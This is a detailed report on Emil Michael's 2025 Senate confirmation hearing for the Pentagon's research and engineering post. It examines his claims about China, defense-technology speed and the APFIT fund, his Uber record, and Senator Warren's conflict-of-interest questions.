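# Emil Michael's 2025 Senate confirmation hearing and his technology priorities for the Pentagon

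## The post, the nominee and how the Senate examined him

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's chief technology officer in May 2025. President Donald Trump had nominated him in January as Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The title changed to "Under Secretary of War" in September 2025, when the department adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name. The appointment needed the Senate's consent, so Michael testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 27 March 2025, where he argued for faster innovation and warned about China. Senators asked him most of their questions in writing, including detailed ones about conflicts of interest.

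### What the office controls

Congress defined the job in section 133a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Under Secretary is the department's chief technology officer, supervises all defense research, prototyping and developmental testing, and advises the Secretary of Defense on them. The Under Secretary ranks third on those matters, after the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, but ranks below the secretaries of the military departments on everything else. The usual description of the post as the Pentagon's third-highest is therefore only partly right.

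An earlier version of the post existed from 1977 to 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Congress revived it in a December 2016 law that split the job of a single under secretary, who had run both technology and weapons buying, into two. One post covers research and engineering, and the other covers acquisition and sustainment, which means buying weapons and keeping them working. The lawmakers who settled the final text wanted a technologist who would "take risks, press the technology envelope, test and experiment" and have some latitude to fail. Critics feared that the split would deepen the "valley of death", the gap in which a working prototype is abandoned because no funded military program is ready to buy it. The lawmakers conceded that separating the two jobs could cause problems, but said good leadership could mitigate them.

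Before the hearing, Michael described the office's scope in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*. As of March 2025, the Under Secretary had full authority over the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research. The directors of the Missile Defense Agency and the Office of Strategic Capital also reported to the Under Secretary. The Office of Strategic Capital uses federal financing to attract private investment in technologies the military needs.

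The Under Secretary oversaw developmental testing, which engineers do while a design can still change. A separate director handled operational testing, which checks whether a finished system works in realistic conditions. The Under Secretary also oversaw the center that certifies whether the military services are budgeting enough for test ranges, ten federally funded research centers, and the Pentagon's archive of technical reports.

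The Under Secretary's office did not control most of the routes by which a new technology reaches troops. The acquisition executives of the Army, Navy and Air Force ran the programs that develop and buy equipment, and the Under Secretary could only try to align research with their plans. The Under Secretary was an adviser on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the military body that decides what capabilities the forces need. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was charged with spreading data and AI tools through the department, and Michael said the Under Secretary "should work closely" with it. "Trusted artificial intelligence and autonomy" was also on the Under Secretary's own list of critical technologies, so both offices had a claim on the subject.

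The office had also lost some of the organizations that reported to it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had until recently reported to the Under Secretary, but by March 2025 its director reported to the Secretary. Citing an unnamed source, Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* that the unit's new head would still report directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon's microelectronics agency had moved to the acquisition side in January 2021. Accounts conflict on whether the Space Development Agency, which builds military satellite networks, reported to the Under Secretary. The Congressional Research Service listed it as doing so in February 2024, while Michael wrote only of a collaborative relationship. Michael's account seems more reliable, since Senator Kevin Cramer directed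 his questions about the agency's contracts to the Air Force nominee at the hearing.

Michael wrote in an answer that a company's chief technology officer usually oversees all its engineers directly, while the Pentagon's must advise many organizations with different systems, according to Defense Daily's *Nominee For DoD CTO Sees Room For Culture Change; Supports APFIT Program*. He would therefore depend on people who did not work for him to carry out any promise he made about fielding weapons.

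### The nominee and the legal requirement

Michael's family, Christians from Egypt, emigrated to the United States, and he went to public school in New Rochelle, New York. He has a degree from Harvard and a law degree from Stanford, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025). He entered the Pentagon through the White House Fellows program and became a special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates. He led projects in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan in that job, according to Stanford Law School's *Emil Michael, JD ’98, Confirmed as Undersecretary of Defense*, and by his own account was a lead on Gates's drive to move money from overhead to fighting forces. He left the Pentagon in 2011. He was chief operating officer of Klout, a social media analytics company, before serving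 as Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017. From 2014 to 2017 he also sat on the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on management. He has since invested in and advised start-ups.

Section 133a requires the Under Secretary to have "an extensive technology, science, or engineering background" and experience of "managing complex or advanced technological programs". The committee quoted both conditions to Michael and asked how he met them. In a two-sentence reply, he cited decades of leadership in technology businesses and his management of large organizations, including Uber. He also said that his involvement with more than fifty technology companies had taught him "the hard tradeoffs" of bringing new ideas to fruition.

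Michael has a fair case on the first condition, because the word "or" makes a background in technology enough, and the law does not define one. His case is weaker if the clause is read as requiring technical training, since he offered no scientific or engineering work of his own. The second condition is harder to judge from his reply, in which he named companies but no program. He came closer in his opening statement, where he said he had learned from Gates how to get things done fast, and gave as examples the crash effort to buy mine-resistant vehicles and the campaign against roadside bombs. He did not say what part he had played in either, and no senator asked him about it during the hearing.

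### The stages of confirmation

Trump sent Michael's nomination to the Senate on Inauguration Day, 20 January 2025. The Armed Services Committee then collected paperwork from him, including his answers to the advance policy questions and a questionnaire on his biography and finances. It held the hearing on 27 March. Senators then had two business days to submit questions for the record, which nominees answer in writing. On 8 April the committee reported the nomination to the full Senate and recommended approval.

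Floor action took another five weeks. On 12 May the majority leader, John Thune, filed a cloture petition signed by 17 Republicans, which is printed in the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2025). Cloture is a vote to end debate, and for nominations it needs only a simple majority. The Senate invoked it on 14 May and confirmed Michael the same day by 54 votes to 43, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Wednesday, May 14, 2025* (2025). The whole process took 114 days. Michael took the oath on 20 May. James Mazol had performed the duties of the post during the early months of the administration. The last person the Senate had confirmed to it was Heidi Shyu, who served under President Biden, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Emil Michael as Pentagon CTO*.

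Nearly all of the public record is in one volume, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nominations of* (2026). Michael's opening statement is on pages 11 to 14, first as he delivered it and then as he had prepared it. Only the spoken version includes a line about weapons that are "better, cheaper, and faster", which his office later quoted as written testimony. The senators' oral questions to all four nominees are on pages 17 to 48, the advance policy questions on pages 201 to 225, and the questions for the record on pages 225 to 248. The committee printed only the first part of the questionnaire and kept the answers to parts B to F in its own files.

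### The hearing

Michael appeared before the committee on a panel with three other nominees: Troy Meink, for Secretary of the Air Force; Michael Duffey, for the acquisition and sustainment post; and Keith Bass, to run health affairs. The session ran from 9:31 to 11:44 a.m. Senators questioned the panel in five-minute rounds, which each senator could divide among the four nominees or use on one.

Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chairman, arrived late, so Senator Deb Fischer presided in his place and entered his opening remarks in writing. The Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on Senior DoD Nominations* (2025) carries the same text. Wicker wanted Michael to ensure that American innovators "regain technological superiority against our adversaries, starting with China". "Regain" implies that the United States had already lost its lead, at least in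 some areas. Wicker joked about "a very small company called Uber" and said that Michael's varied experience gave him a "unique appreciation" of the challenges ahead. He also called for an aggressive vision for innovation that would "result in production at scale", though production is mostly the responsibility of Duffey's office and the military services.

Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat, spoke in person and was more specific about the job. He listed artificial intelligence, quantum computing, hypersonics, biotechnology and microelectronics as the investments Michael would manage, and warned that Michael would have to defend them while the department dealt with nearer-term needs. He told Michael to overcome the valley of death by tying research more closely to the services' buying programs and to the big contractors. He also called for protecting and investing in the people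 and facilities of DARPA, the defense laboratories and the test ranges. In the transcript, Reed credits Michael with "10 years" at the Defense Department and the Defense Business Board, but Michael's own dates do not add up to that, and Reed may well have said "tenures".

Eighteen senators took a turn. Seven of them put a question to Michael individually, for a total of about nine.

| Senator | Subject of the question to Michael | Page |
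|---|---|---|
| Reed | Dismissals of technical staff | 19 |
| Shaheen | Whether the department has enough resources | 23 |
| King | Support for university, government and private research | 26 |
| Budd | Keeping new technology out of Chinese hands | 28 |
| Tuberville | Retaining engineers (asked jointly of Meink) | 35 |
| Kelly | Lessons from industry for shipbuilding (two questions) | 42–43 |
| Wicker | Whether he had read the FoRGED Act, Wicker's bill to overhaul weapons buying | 43 |
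| Wicker | Spreading research funding beyond the coasts | 47 |

He also answered questions put to all four nominees. Fischer asked the committee's standard questions about conflicts of interest and cooperation with Congress, and Senator Mazie Hirono asked about sexual misconduct and the handling of classified information.

Meink drew most of the attention. Fifteen of the eighteen senators questioned him during their turns, often about aircraft for bases in their home states. Four senators, Hirono, Elissa Slotkin, Eric Schmitt and Mark Kelly, spent part of their time on the Signal leak. Officials including Hegseth had shared details of strikes on Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, and this was the committee's first hearing since the news broke. Slotkin, who had once been the target at a similar hearing, recalled that her fellow nominees "just sat there very quietly and got no questions",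 and Michael's experience was closer to theirs.

Senators had so little time that a nominee could leave a hard question unanswered. Reed asked what Michael would do to reverse the dismissal of scientists and engineers, many of whom, he said, were losing their jobs without cause. Michael made no pledge to reverse it. He replied that laboratories such as DARPA should be "fortified as opposed to degraded", and that honoring researchers' successes would attract and keep more of them. Reed pointed out that people were being dismissed regardless of talent, said he hoped Michael could reverse the policy, and ran out of time. Hirono later asked in writing for a commitment to carry out the readiness analysis that, she said, the law required before any firings. Michael did not give one, answering that recruiting and retaining scientists was a priority and that he looked forward to learning more.

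Michael took a clearer position on a smaller issue in his written answers. At the hearing, Wicker had asked approvingly about a program that builds up research at universities with little history of Pentagon funding, and Michael had praised universities away from the coasts. In a written question, Hirono noted that Wicker's own FoRGED Act, which Michael said he had read twice, would abolish the program, and asked whether he supported that. Michael wrote that he "would intend to be very supportive" of the program, which put him at odds with that clause of the chairman's bill.

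Senators submitted 147 questions for the record, compared with about nine asked at the hearing. Senator Elizabeth Warren submitted 94 of them, on subjects including later work for defense contractors, nondisclosure agreements and Signal. At the hearing, she had spent all five of her minutes on Bass and the military's supply of medicines.

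## Competition with China and the pledge to speed up defense technology

Michael argued that the Pentagon needed to move faster because of competition with China. In his opening statement, he said that China has lower labor costs than the United States and steals intellectual property, and that both make its research faster and cheaper. He concluded that time "must be a factor in all of our decisions". He made nearly the same argument in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, adding that China was increasing its spending on basic research faster than the Pentagon was and might take the lead in fields critical to the department.

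Not all of Michael's premises support the case for speed. Cheap labor lowers the cost of China's research, but speeds it up only if China spends the savings on more engineers. Theft can save China time as well as money, but a faster Pentagon does nothing to prevent it and may give thieves newer designs to steal. Speed does shorten the useful life of a stolen design, since a copy matters less once the original's successor is in service. Michael's argument depends on this last point, which he never spelled out.

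Michael spoke of catching up "where we're behind" and widening the gap "where we're ahead", but did not say which technologies the United States was behind in. The nominees beside him were fairly upbeat about the present. Duffey said that "nobody beats us on performance and capability" and that the problem was speed and cost. Meink thought China was evolving faster "in some cases", but that some American programs now moved faster than China's, which he doubted had been true in 2019.

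### The 80 percent claim

Senator Ted Budd asked Michael how he would keep China from obtaining new American technology, including the next fighter aircraft and quantum computing. Michael pointed to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that broke into American telecommunications companies, and to the infiltration of university programs. He said a rival that steals technology can catch up "without 80 percent of the cost" because it innovates on top of "our 80 percent investment".

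If the United States spends $10 billion developing an aircraft and theft saves China 80 percent of that, as Michael's figure implies, China would pay $2 billion for an equivalent. It could develop five such aircraft for $10 billion, and cheaper labor would stretch the money further. Michael gave no source for that figure, and Budd did not ask for one.

The sum is right only if a thief saves the full cost of whatever the victim has already worked out. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute that assumption in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), an article in *International Security*. They argue that weapons have become so complex that copying an advanced one is far harder than it was a century ago. They compare Germany's naval rivalry with Britain before the First World War, when imitation was easier, to China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters. Stolen files lack much of the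 knowledge behind a modern fighter, which lies in the experience of the engineers and companies that built it.

If they are right, the saving is smaller. For example, if stolen files replaced only the early design work, and that work made up 30 percent of the cost (an illustrative figure), China would save $3 billion on the $10 billion aircraft.

The Gillis' argument is mainly about matching the best weapons, though, and China may not need to match them. A missile can sink an aircraft carrier without being a copy of an American one. Stolen data can also reveal a weapon's weaknesses, and exploiting those takes less skill than building the weapon. Software is also easier to copy than a jet engine. So theft probably helps China a good deal, but 80 percent looks too high for the most complex hardware.

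Michael told Budd that the remedy was to stop the theft and end American reliance on Chinese supply chains. Senator Joni Ernst pressed him in writing about a list of foreign institutions whose academic partners may not receive Pentagon research money. She complained that the office he hoped to lead demanded too much proof before listing an institution, such as a Chinese legal document attesting to its military ties. Michael said he looked forward to "re-evaluating the thresholds of evidence" with her but did not promise to lower them.

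### What he meant by "innovation at speed"

Michael called "innovation at speed" the central element of his plans, and used almost the same phrase about Uber. He meant that the Pentagon should take more risks and expect some experiments to fail, because an organization that avoids failure learns slowly. He also wanted it to cancel failing projects quickly and fund only the science and technology that served the administration's mission of "peace through strength".

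That last rule is hard to apply to basic research, whose uses may take years to become clear. Michael conceded in writing that nobody can be sure which technologies will prove revolutionary. Warren asked him about the Pentagon's announcement, a week before the hearing, that it was ending $360 million in grants. He replied that he had not been briefed, but that grants should align with the Secretary's priorities. He did not say how he would tell a failing project from one that no longer fitted current policy.

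He also wanted the Pentagon to write more realistic requirements. In his prepared statement, he described weapons arriving "10 years late and 5x over-budget" because they were "laden with desires from all corners". He said small companies should face less paperwork and contractors should bear some of the cost of their failures and delays.

Michael never explained how he would make contractors pay. Senator Dan Sullivan asked in writing how he would hold Boeing accountable for the new F-47 fighter, given the company's troubles with the KC-46 tanker. Michael answered that his office would provide independent assessments of technical risk and schedule. Such assessments can warn of a failure, but the contract determines who pays for it, and Michael told Warren that his office did not enter into acquisition contracts. When Warren asked whether he would seek refunds from companies that overcharged,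 he offered to support the acquisition office. Making contractors carry more risk also conflicts somewhat with bringing in new ones, since a start-up can absorb much smaller losses than Boeing.

### The valley of death and the fund meant to bridge it

The valley of death is largely a problem of timing. A small company might finish a working drone this spring that an Army unit wants, but the Army has no money set aside because it planned this year's budget before the drone existed. Officials have to establish a requirement, put the purchase into a future budget plan and wait for Congress to provide the funds. The first money can often take two years to arrive, according to the Department of War's *What is APFIT*. By then, the company may have closed because it had to pay its staff without orders, or the drone's design may be out of date.

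Michael gave a similar diagnosis in writing, blaming a lack of money in the year a technology is ready and military requirements that change more slowly than technology does. He also noted that many weapons programs have no planned point for adding new technology. He wrote that slow decisions cause "indecision fatigue" among companies hoping to sell to the Pentagon.

His favorite remedy was an existing fund, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), which began in fiscal 2022 and belongs to the office he was about to lead. APFIT pays between $10 million and $50 million for early production of a finished product. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the conditions:

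- A government organization must submit the proposal, since companies cannot apply directly.
- The main supplier must be American, and must be either a small business or a company that does limited or no traditional defense work.
- Development must be complete by the time of the award, because the money can buy products but cannot pay for research or testing.
- The award should ideally buy the first 10 to 25 percent of what the military expects to need, and a company can win only once.

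In the drone example, the Army would sponsor the company, APFIT would buy the first batch, and the regular budget would fund later purchases once that money arrived. A company still developing a prototype would get no funding.

Michael wrote that APFIT gets technology into production "up to two years sooner". The Pentagon goes further and gives two years as the average. The Department of Defense explains that this number measures how much earlier APFIT's money arrives than budgeted funds, not how much earlier troops receive the product. In the same document, the department says that APFIT "does not control the pace of contract execution" and that sponsors may have up to three years to commit the money. Two years is therefore a fair estimate of the wait for funding that APFIT can remove, though some of that gain could be lost in contracting, and the estimate comes from the office that runs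 the fund.

The Pentagon also reports that $935 million of awards from fiscal 2022 to 2025 led to more than $3.2 billion in follow-on contracts and commitments, or about $3.40 for each dollar. But applicants improve their chances by showing that a military service already plans to buy the product in later years, so some of the $3.2 billion would probably have been spent anyway. This preference makes the claim about speed more believable, because APFIT can bring forward a purchase that a service has already scheduled. It also favors companies that have already made most of the move from prototypes to regular military sales.

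APFIT has grown quickly under Michael. Its total awards passed $1 billion with the first round of fiscal 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces First Round of FY 2026 APFIT Projects*. They had passed $2 billion by 14 July 2026, when the Pentagon announced another 24 projects, MeriTalk reported. APFIT awarded more in that fiscal year than in its first four combined. Michael had promised to "leverage and improve" such models, but he cannot take all the credit for the growth because Congress provides the money.

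APFIT remains tiny compared with the system it is meant to bypass. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon planned to invest nearly $2.4 trillion in 106 of its costliest weapon programs. All APFIT awards so far total less than 0.1 percent of that.

### What he promised the senators

Michael did not promise Reed and Hirono anything about the dismissed scientists. Before the hearing, the committee had also asked him what "health metrics" could show whether the research workforce was large enough for its tasks. He said he looked forward to learning about ways to do that, but gave no figure for laboratory staffing that senators could later use to judge him.

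Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked the nominees how they reconciled their calls for more resources with reports that Hegseth would cut the defense budget by 8 percent a year for five years. Such cuts would total about 34 percent. Duffey said that the reports were wrong and that Hegseth only wanted to move 8 percent of the planned budget to new priorities. Michael did not take a side. He said that a new leader first looks at the mission and whether the resources match it, and that he would do so early on. He was a little firmer in writing, where he said that the Secretary's planning guidance should ensure minimum funding for science and technology, though he did not name a level.

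Wicker's question about the FoRGED Act was friendlier. Michael drew laughter by answering that he had read it "twice", and Sullivan told him the answer had earned him some points, but it did not commit him to supporting anything in the bill. To spread research beyond the coasts, Michael suggested using small-business research grants and putting idle factories to work making components that now come from adversaries. He named universities in Indiana and Illinois, and Wicker added "Mississippi", but Michael did not offer money to any of these places.

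Michael made his clearest commitments in written replies to Sullivan. They concerned process and included no date or target for delivering weapons. He promised to review a congressional commission's proposals for reforming the Pentagon's budget process and to form "whatever working groups and guidance are necessary" to carry out reforms quickly. He agreed to review the commission's advice on purchasing rules and to work with Congress on the valley of death "without hesitation". He also said the military services would benefit from more freedom to shift money between programs.

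### The reorganization of January 2026

Wicker had asked in writing whether Michael needed the power to take control of a military service's research effort if it fell short of its goals. The head of acquisition had that power before Congress split the post, but the new research post did not. Michael replied that he would review the matter once in office.

In January 2026 Hegseth made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and expanded his oversight to six innovation organizations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Michael was already in charge of DARPA, the Office of Strategic Capital, the center that oversees test ranges and, since August 2025, the CDAO. Hegseth added the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new ways to use military technology, according to the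 Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. His memo also replaced three overlapping oversight bodies with a single "Action Group" led by Michael, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

This fits what Michael told the committee about reducing duplication. Three organizations now have distinct jobs: the Defense Innovation Unit brings in commercial products, DARPA develops technology that only the military needs, and the Strategic Capabilities Office works on new operational concepts.

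It is less clear how much control he has over them. The Department of War's memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), has him set "direction and priority" while the organizations deliver "with operational independence". In May, Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee that Hegseth had realigned the Defense Innovation Unit and the CDAO "under my leadership". But Vincent's unnamed source said the unit's next head would still report directly to Hegseth. Both could be true if Michael sets the unit's priorities while its director reports to Hegseth.

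The memo also said that "Innovation cannot be centralized" and gave the military services 90 days to plan how their own laboratories and innovation offices would organize around the three jobs. This arrangement provided much less power than Wicker had described.

### Fielding speed and testing since he took office

The Pentagon has not become faster at delivering weapons, by the broadest independent measure. In June 2025, a few weeks after Michael took office, GAO reported that major weapon programs took an average of almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. A year later the average had risen to more than 12 years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The true figure may be higher because several programs had fallen behind and not set new delivery dates. Michael can hardly be blamed for most of this,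 because the average covers programs that began long before he arrived and are run by other officials.

Congress created the Pentagon's rapid pathway so that programs could produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. Michael had written that prototyping, with timely planning, delivered capabilities "two to five years faster" than the traditional route. But GAO found that seven of the eight programs it examined on the pathway still relied on immature technology, MeriTalk reported. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO concluded that starting with such technology was slowing delivery. This suggests that a program can lose time by starting too soon, though Michael's figure may still hold for prototypes that start from proven technology.

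Pressure for speed may also weaken testing. Tests tend to come late in a project, often after the schedule has slipped, so a manager under orders to deliver has a reason to shorten them. In his written answers, Michael called thorough testing under realistic conditions "critical" and warned that commercial products are often not designed to withstand jamming or cyberattack. He promised to check whether the test ranges could meet the demand from new technologies such as hypersonic weapons. But he also wanted to move faster from developmental to operational testing, and to ask whether the value of every step in the buying process justified the burden on innovators. He did not say which tests, if any, would fail to meet that standard.

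In December 2025, GAO argued that better testing would help get weapons to troops sooner and made 13 recommendations, mostly for revising test policies to follow leading practices in product development, according to Breaking Defense's *To field weapons quicker, Pentagon should improve testing and evaluation process* (2025). *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported GAO's finding that the problems had persisted through administrations "over the past 35 years", long before Michael's tenure. Still, Michael can work on this part of the problem directly, because his office supervises developmental testing and is supposed to spot immature technology before a program depends on it.

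## The Uber record, conflicts of interest and the confirmation vote

Michael offered his years at Uber as proof that he could build something new quickly and that the public had benefited from his work there. In his opening statement, he told the committee that the company had "reduced drunk driving deaths by half". His prepared text made the slightly more careful claim that drunk driving had fallen "by almost half". He gave no source for either claim, and no senator asked for one.

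### The drunk-driving claim

Drunk-driving deaths did not fall nationally while Michael was at Uber. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted roughly 10,100 deaths in drunk-driving crashes in 2013, when he joined, and 10,900 in 2017, when he left. Uber could still have prevented some deaths, since the total might have risen further without it. Because Uber reached cities at different times, researchers have tried to isolate its effect by comparing cities where it had launched with cities still waiting for it. If Uber prevents drunk driving, deaths should fall after a launch relative to the cities without the service.

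Brad Greenwood and Sunil Wattal used this method in California. In *Show Me the Way to Go Home* (2017), they estimated that alcohol-related road deaths fell by 3.6 to 5.6 percent after UberX, the company's cheaper service, arrived. Noli Brazil and David Kirk (2016) studied the 100 most populous US metropolitan areas and found no link between Uber's arrival and traffic deaths, including drunk-driving deaths.

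A launch date is a crude measure of Uber's presence, because a city with a handful of drivers counts the same as one with thousands. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis (2021) avoided this problem by using Uber's own monthly records of rides in each neighborhood. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths nationally by 6.1 percent. That is probably the best single figure to compare with Emil Michael's, and it is about an eighth as large.

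The result closest to his came from Jessica Lynn Peck (2017), who estimated that alcohol-related collisions in New York City fell by 25 to 35 percent after Uber arrived. But Peck studied a single dense city and counted collisions rather than deaths. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi (2020) found that traffic deaths of all kinds rose by about 3 percent after ride-hailing arrived, perhaps because it put more cars on the road.

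Uber may well have saved lives, but Michael exaggerated the effect several times over. His spoken version was the worse of the two because there is weaker evidence for a large drop in deaths than for a large drop in collisions.

### The conduct in Warren's letter

More than three weeks before the hearing, Senator Warren (2025) told Michael in a letter that his "history of misconduct" and his ties to technology companies worried her. The letter was dated 2 March and released the next day. She relied on press reports for her account of his conduct at Uber.

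In November 2014 Ben Smith of BuzzFeed reported that Michael had suggested, at a dinner in Manhattan, that Uber could spend a million dollars on a team to look into the personal lives of reporters who criticized it. Smith added that Michael had not said that Uber was doing this or planned to. Michael apologized in a statement, saying that the remarks were wrong and did not reflect his views. Warren wrote that he had "recommended silencing journalists", which is harsher than Smith's account, though Michael was a senior executive and did not deny making the suggestion.

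Another report concerned a 2014 visit by Michael and other Uber executives to an escort-karaoke bar in Seoul. An Uber employee complained about the visit to human resources. The technology news site The Information broke the story in March 2017, and Senator Elizabeth Warren cited later articles in The Guardian and Forbes. In her letter, she said Michael was in the group but did not accuse him of anything further at the bar. Her press office went further in *Warren Presses Defense Research & Engineering Nominee to Address Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which lists "taking employees" there among the scandals that preceded his departure and makes him sound like the organizer.

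The more serious allegation about Seoul concerned a later phone call. Warren, citing Forbes, wrote that when the story was about to break, Michael allegedly called a witness, a former girlfriend of Uber's co-founder, and asked her to keep quiet and pretend that the venue had been an ordinary karaoke bar. Michael said at the time that he had called to warn her that reporters might contact her. He said that she remembered the conversation differently and that he was "very sorry if the purpose of my call was misunderstood".

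Uber hired a law firm to examine its workplace culture after a former engineer publicly described sexual harassment there. Michael left in June 2017. Warren, citing The New York Times, wrote that the investigators had recommended his departure because of his connection to the company's scandals. The recommendation was not a finding that he had harassed anyone, and Warren did not present it as one.

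### His answers about conduct

None of this came up at the hearing, where nobody asked Michael about his conduct at Uber. Hirono asked all four nominees, as she asks every nominee, whether they had ever made unwanted requests for sexual favors or committed sexual harassment or assault as adults, and whether they had ever faced discipline or reached a settlement over such conduct. Michael answered no to both questions.

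Michael came closest to discussing it in his written answers before the hearing. The committee had asked what he would do if an employee complained of sexual harassment or discrimination. He began by defending himself: "I have always conducted myself with integrity and professionalism in every role". He then wrote that harassment had no place in the department, and promised to uphold standards of conduct and learn what the inspector general and victim advocates could offer, but he did not describe how he would handle a complaint.

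After the hearing, Warren asked Michael most of the questions from her letter again, many word for word. In one, she still asked whether he would release people from nondisclosure agreements "before your nomination hearing", which had already taken place. The exchange is in the hearing volume on GovInfo, the government's document site.

| What Warren asked | Michael's answer |
|---|---|
| Is it appropriate to use public money to "dig up dirt" on journalists? | "Absolutely not" |
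| Will you promise not to retaliate against critical reporters or news outlets? | Yes |
| How often has anyone accused you of sexual harassment, assault or creating a hostile work environment? | "None" |
| Have you requested or paid for a nondisclosure agreement about your conduct? | No |
| Have you ever retaliated against someone who reported misconduct? | No |
| Will you sell any stock you own in defense contractors? | See the ethics agreement |
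| Will you avoid matters involving former employers and clients for four years? | Will follow the rules on jobs after government |
| Will you avoid paid work for defense contractors, and lobbying the department, for four years after leaving? | Will follow the rules on jobs after government |
| Will you post your official calendar every month? | Will release it if the law requires |

Asked about journalists, Michael disowned the idea from the 2014 dinner without mentioning it. He promised not to retaliate against them by investigating them or restricting their access to Pentagon officials and buildings.

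His answers about workplace conduct were just as short but less conclusive. "None" may be accurate, since the complaint about Seoul, as Warren described it, concerned a visit by several executives and may not have accused Michael personally. But the answer left out an episode that any reader of her letter would have had in mind. His denial that he had ever sought a nondisclosure agreement doesn't address the alleged phone call, because he could have asked someone to keep quiet without asking them to sign anything. Warren could have asked about the call directly, but she never mentioned Uber, Seoul or the dinner by name in her 94 questions for the record, so Michael could answer them all without discussing any of the three.

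### The companies that worried Warren

Warren's other concern was that Michael would be in a position to help companies he had worked for or invested in. She named three.

Her best example was D-Wave, which makes quantum computers. Michael had led DPCM Capital, a shell company set up to raise money from investors and take a private business public by merging with it. It merged with D-Wave in August 2022. In October 2024 D-Wave became "awardable" on a Pentagon marketplace, so defense officials could buy from it through a faster process, though the status did not mean that any had. Reed had listed quantum computing among the investments Michael would manage. The marketplace belonged to the CDAO, which has reported to Michael since August 2025, so the potential conflict grew after he took office.

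Warren was less precise about Michael's interest in D-Wave. She wrote that he "now" led DPCM, but DPCM was a shell company whose purpose ended once its merger with D-Wave was complete. Any conflict in 2025 would have come from shares he still held or a continuing role at D-Wave, and she did not show that he had either.

Her other two examples were weaker. She suggested that Michael might help Uber win agreements to provide rides from military bases, and cited one that Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama made in December 2024. But a base can evidently make such a deal without the Pentagon's chief technology officer. She also raised the possibility of a speech-recognition contract for Tellme Networks, where Michael had been an executive. Microsoft bought Tellme in 2007, so by 2025 he had little reason to favor it.

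Warren might have asked about the rest of Michael's portfolio. He had cited fifty-odd technology companies as a qualification for the job, and any that he still partly owned was a possible conflict, particularly since he wanted the Pentagon to buy more from young technology firms. A stake in a private start-up is also harder to divest than listed stock, because there may be no ready buyer.

In the letter, she urged him to sell anything that the Pentagon's contracts and investment priorities could affect, but she did not ask him to commit to this in any of the nine questions at the end. She did ask after the hearing, but only about "defense contractor stock", a term that might not cover a start-up that hoped to sell to the Pentagon but had not yet done so. Michael did not say whether he owned any such stock. He referred her to the ethics agreement he had signed on 10 March, which the committee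 already had. Nominees negotiate these agreements with government ethics lawyers, and list in them the assets they will sell, the positions they will give up and the matters they will avoid. His reply was proper, but the hearing volume does not identify the companies whose holdings he had agreed to sell.

### What the law required and what Warren wanted

Before the hearing, the committee asked Michael to agree "without qualification" to recuse himself from matters that raised a financial conflict. He replied that he would comply with section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal law that would have bound him anyway.

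Section 208 bars officials from taking a substantial personal part in a specific matter, such as a contract or a grant, that would affect their finances. The rule also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organization the official helps to run, and anyone the official is negotiating with for a future job. An official can comply by staying out of the matter or selling the asset. The government can also waive the rule if it decides the interest is too small to influence the official's work.

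The law covers an official's current financial interests and largely ignores past ties. If Michael owned D-Wave shares while the Pentagon was considering a contract with the company, he would have to stay out of the decision or obtain a waiver. If he sold the shares, section 208 would no longer bar him from taking part, even though he had helped take D-Wave public. Separate ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving a former employer for one year after they leave it, unless an ethics official allows them to take part, but Michael had left Uber almost eight years earlier.

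To close that gap, Warren asked him to recuse himself for four years from any matter in which a former employer or client was a party, whether or not he still had a financial stake in it. She also asked him not to lobby the department for four years after leaving, or take pay during that time from any company he had overseen or dealt with in office. She pointed out that his predecessor, Heidi Shyu, had accepted the four-year recusal, although President Biden's ethics pledge required only two years.

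One could reasonably object to her terms. Congress created the post for a technologist, and someone who has spent a career in technology will have many former employers and clients. A four-year ban on working for any company Michael had dealt with would rule out much of the industry, and such terms might discourage good candidates. Michael didn't make that argument, writing only that the existing rules were "appropriate and sufficient to protect the public interest."

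Michael also answered four different questions with the same paragraph about jobs after government. It fit the three questions about lobbying and future work but did not address the fourth, which was about recusal while in office. He did not answer the first request in Warren's letter.

Several of his other replies were narrower than her questions. She asked whether people with conflicts of interest should influence the Pentagon's purchases, and he wrote that people with "material" conflicts should not. When she asked about contacts with foreign governments in the previous five years, he said he had disclosed them in his security-clearance form, which is confidential, and in his committee questionnaire, most of which the committee did not publish. His refusal to post his calendar may matter more in practice, because the calendar would show which companies he was meeting. He offered to release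 it in response to freedom of information requests, which can take months or years.

Even under Warren's terms, Michael would have had to recuse himself only when a former employer or client was a party to the matter. He could still have decided that the Pentagon should spend more on quantum computing in general, which might have helped D-Wave as much as a contract.

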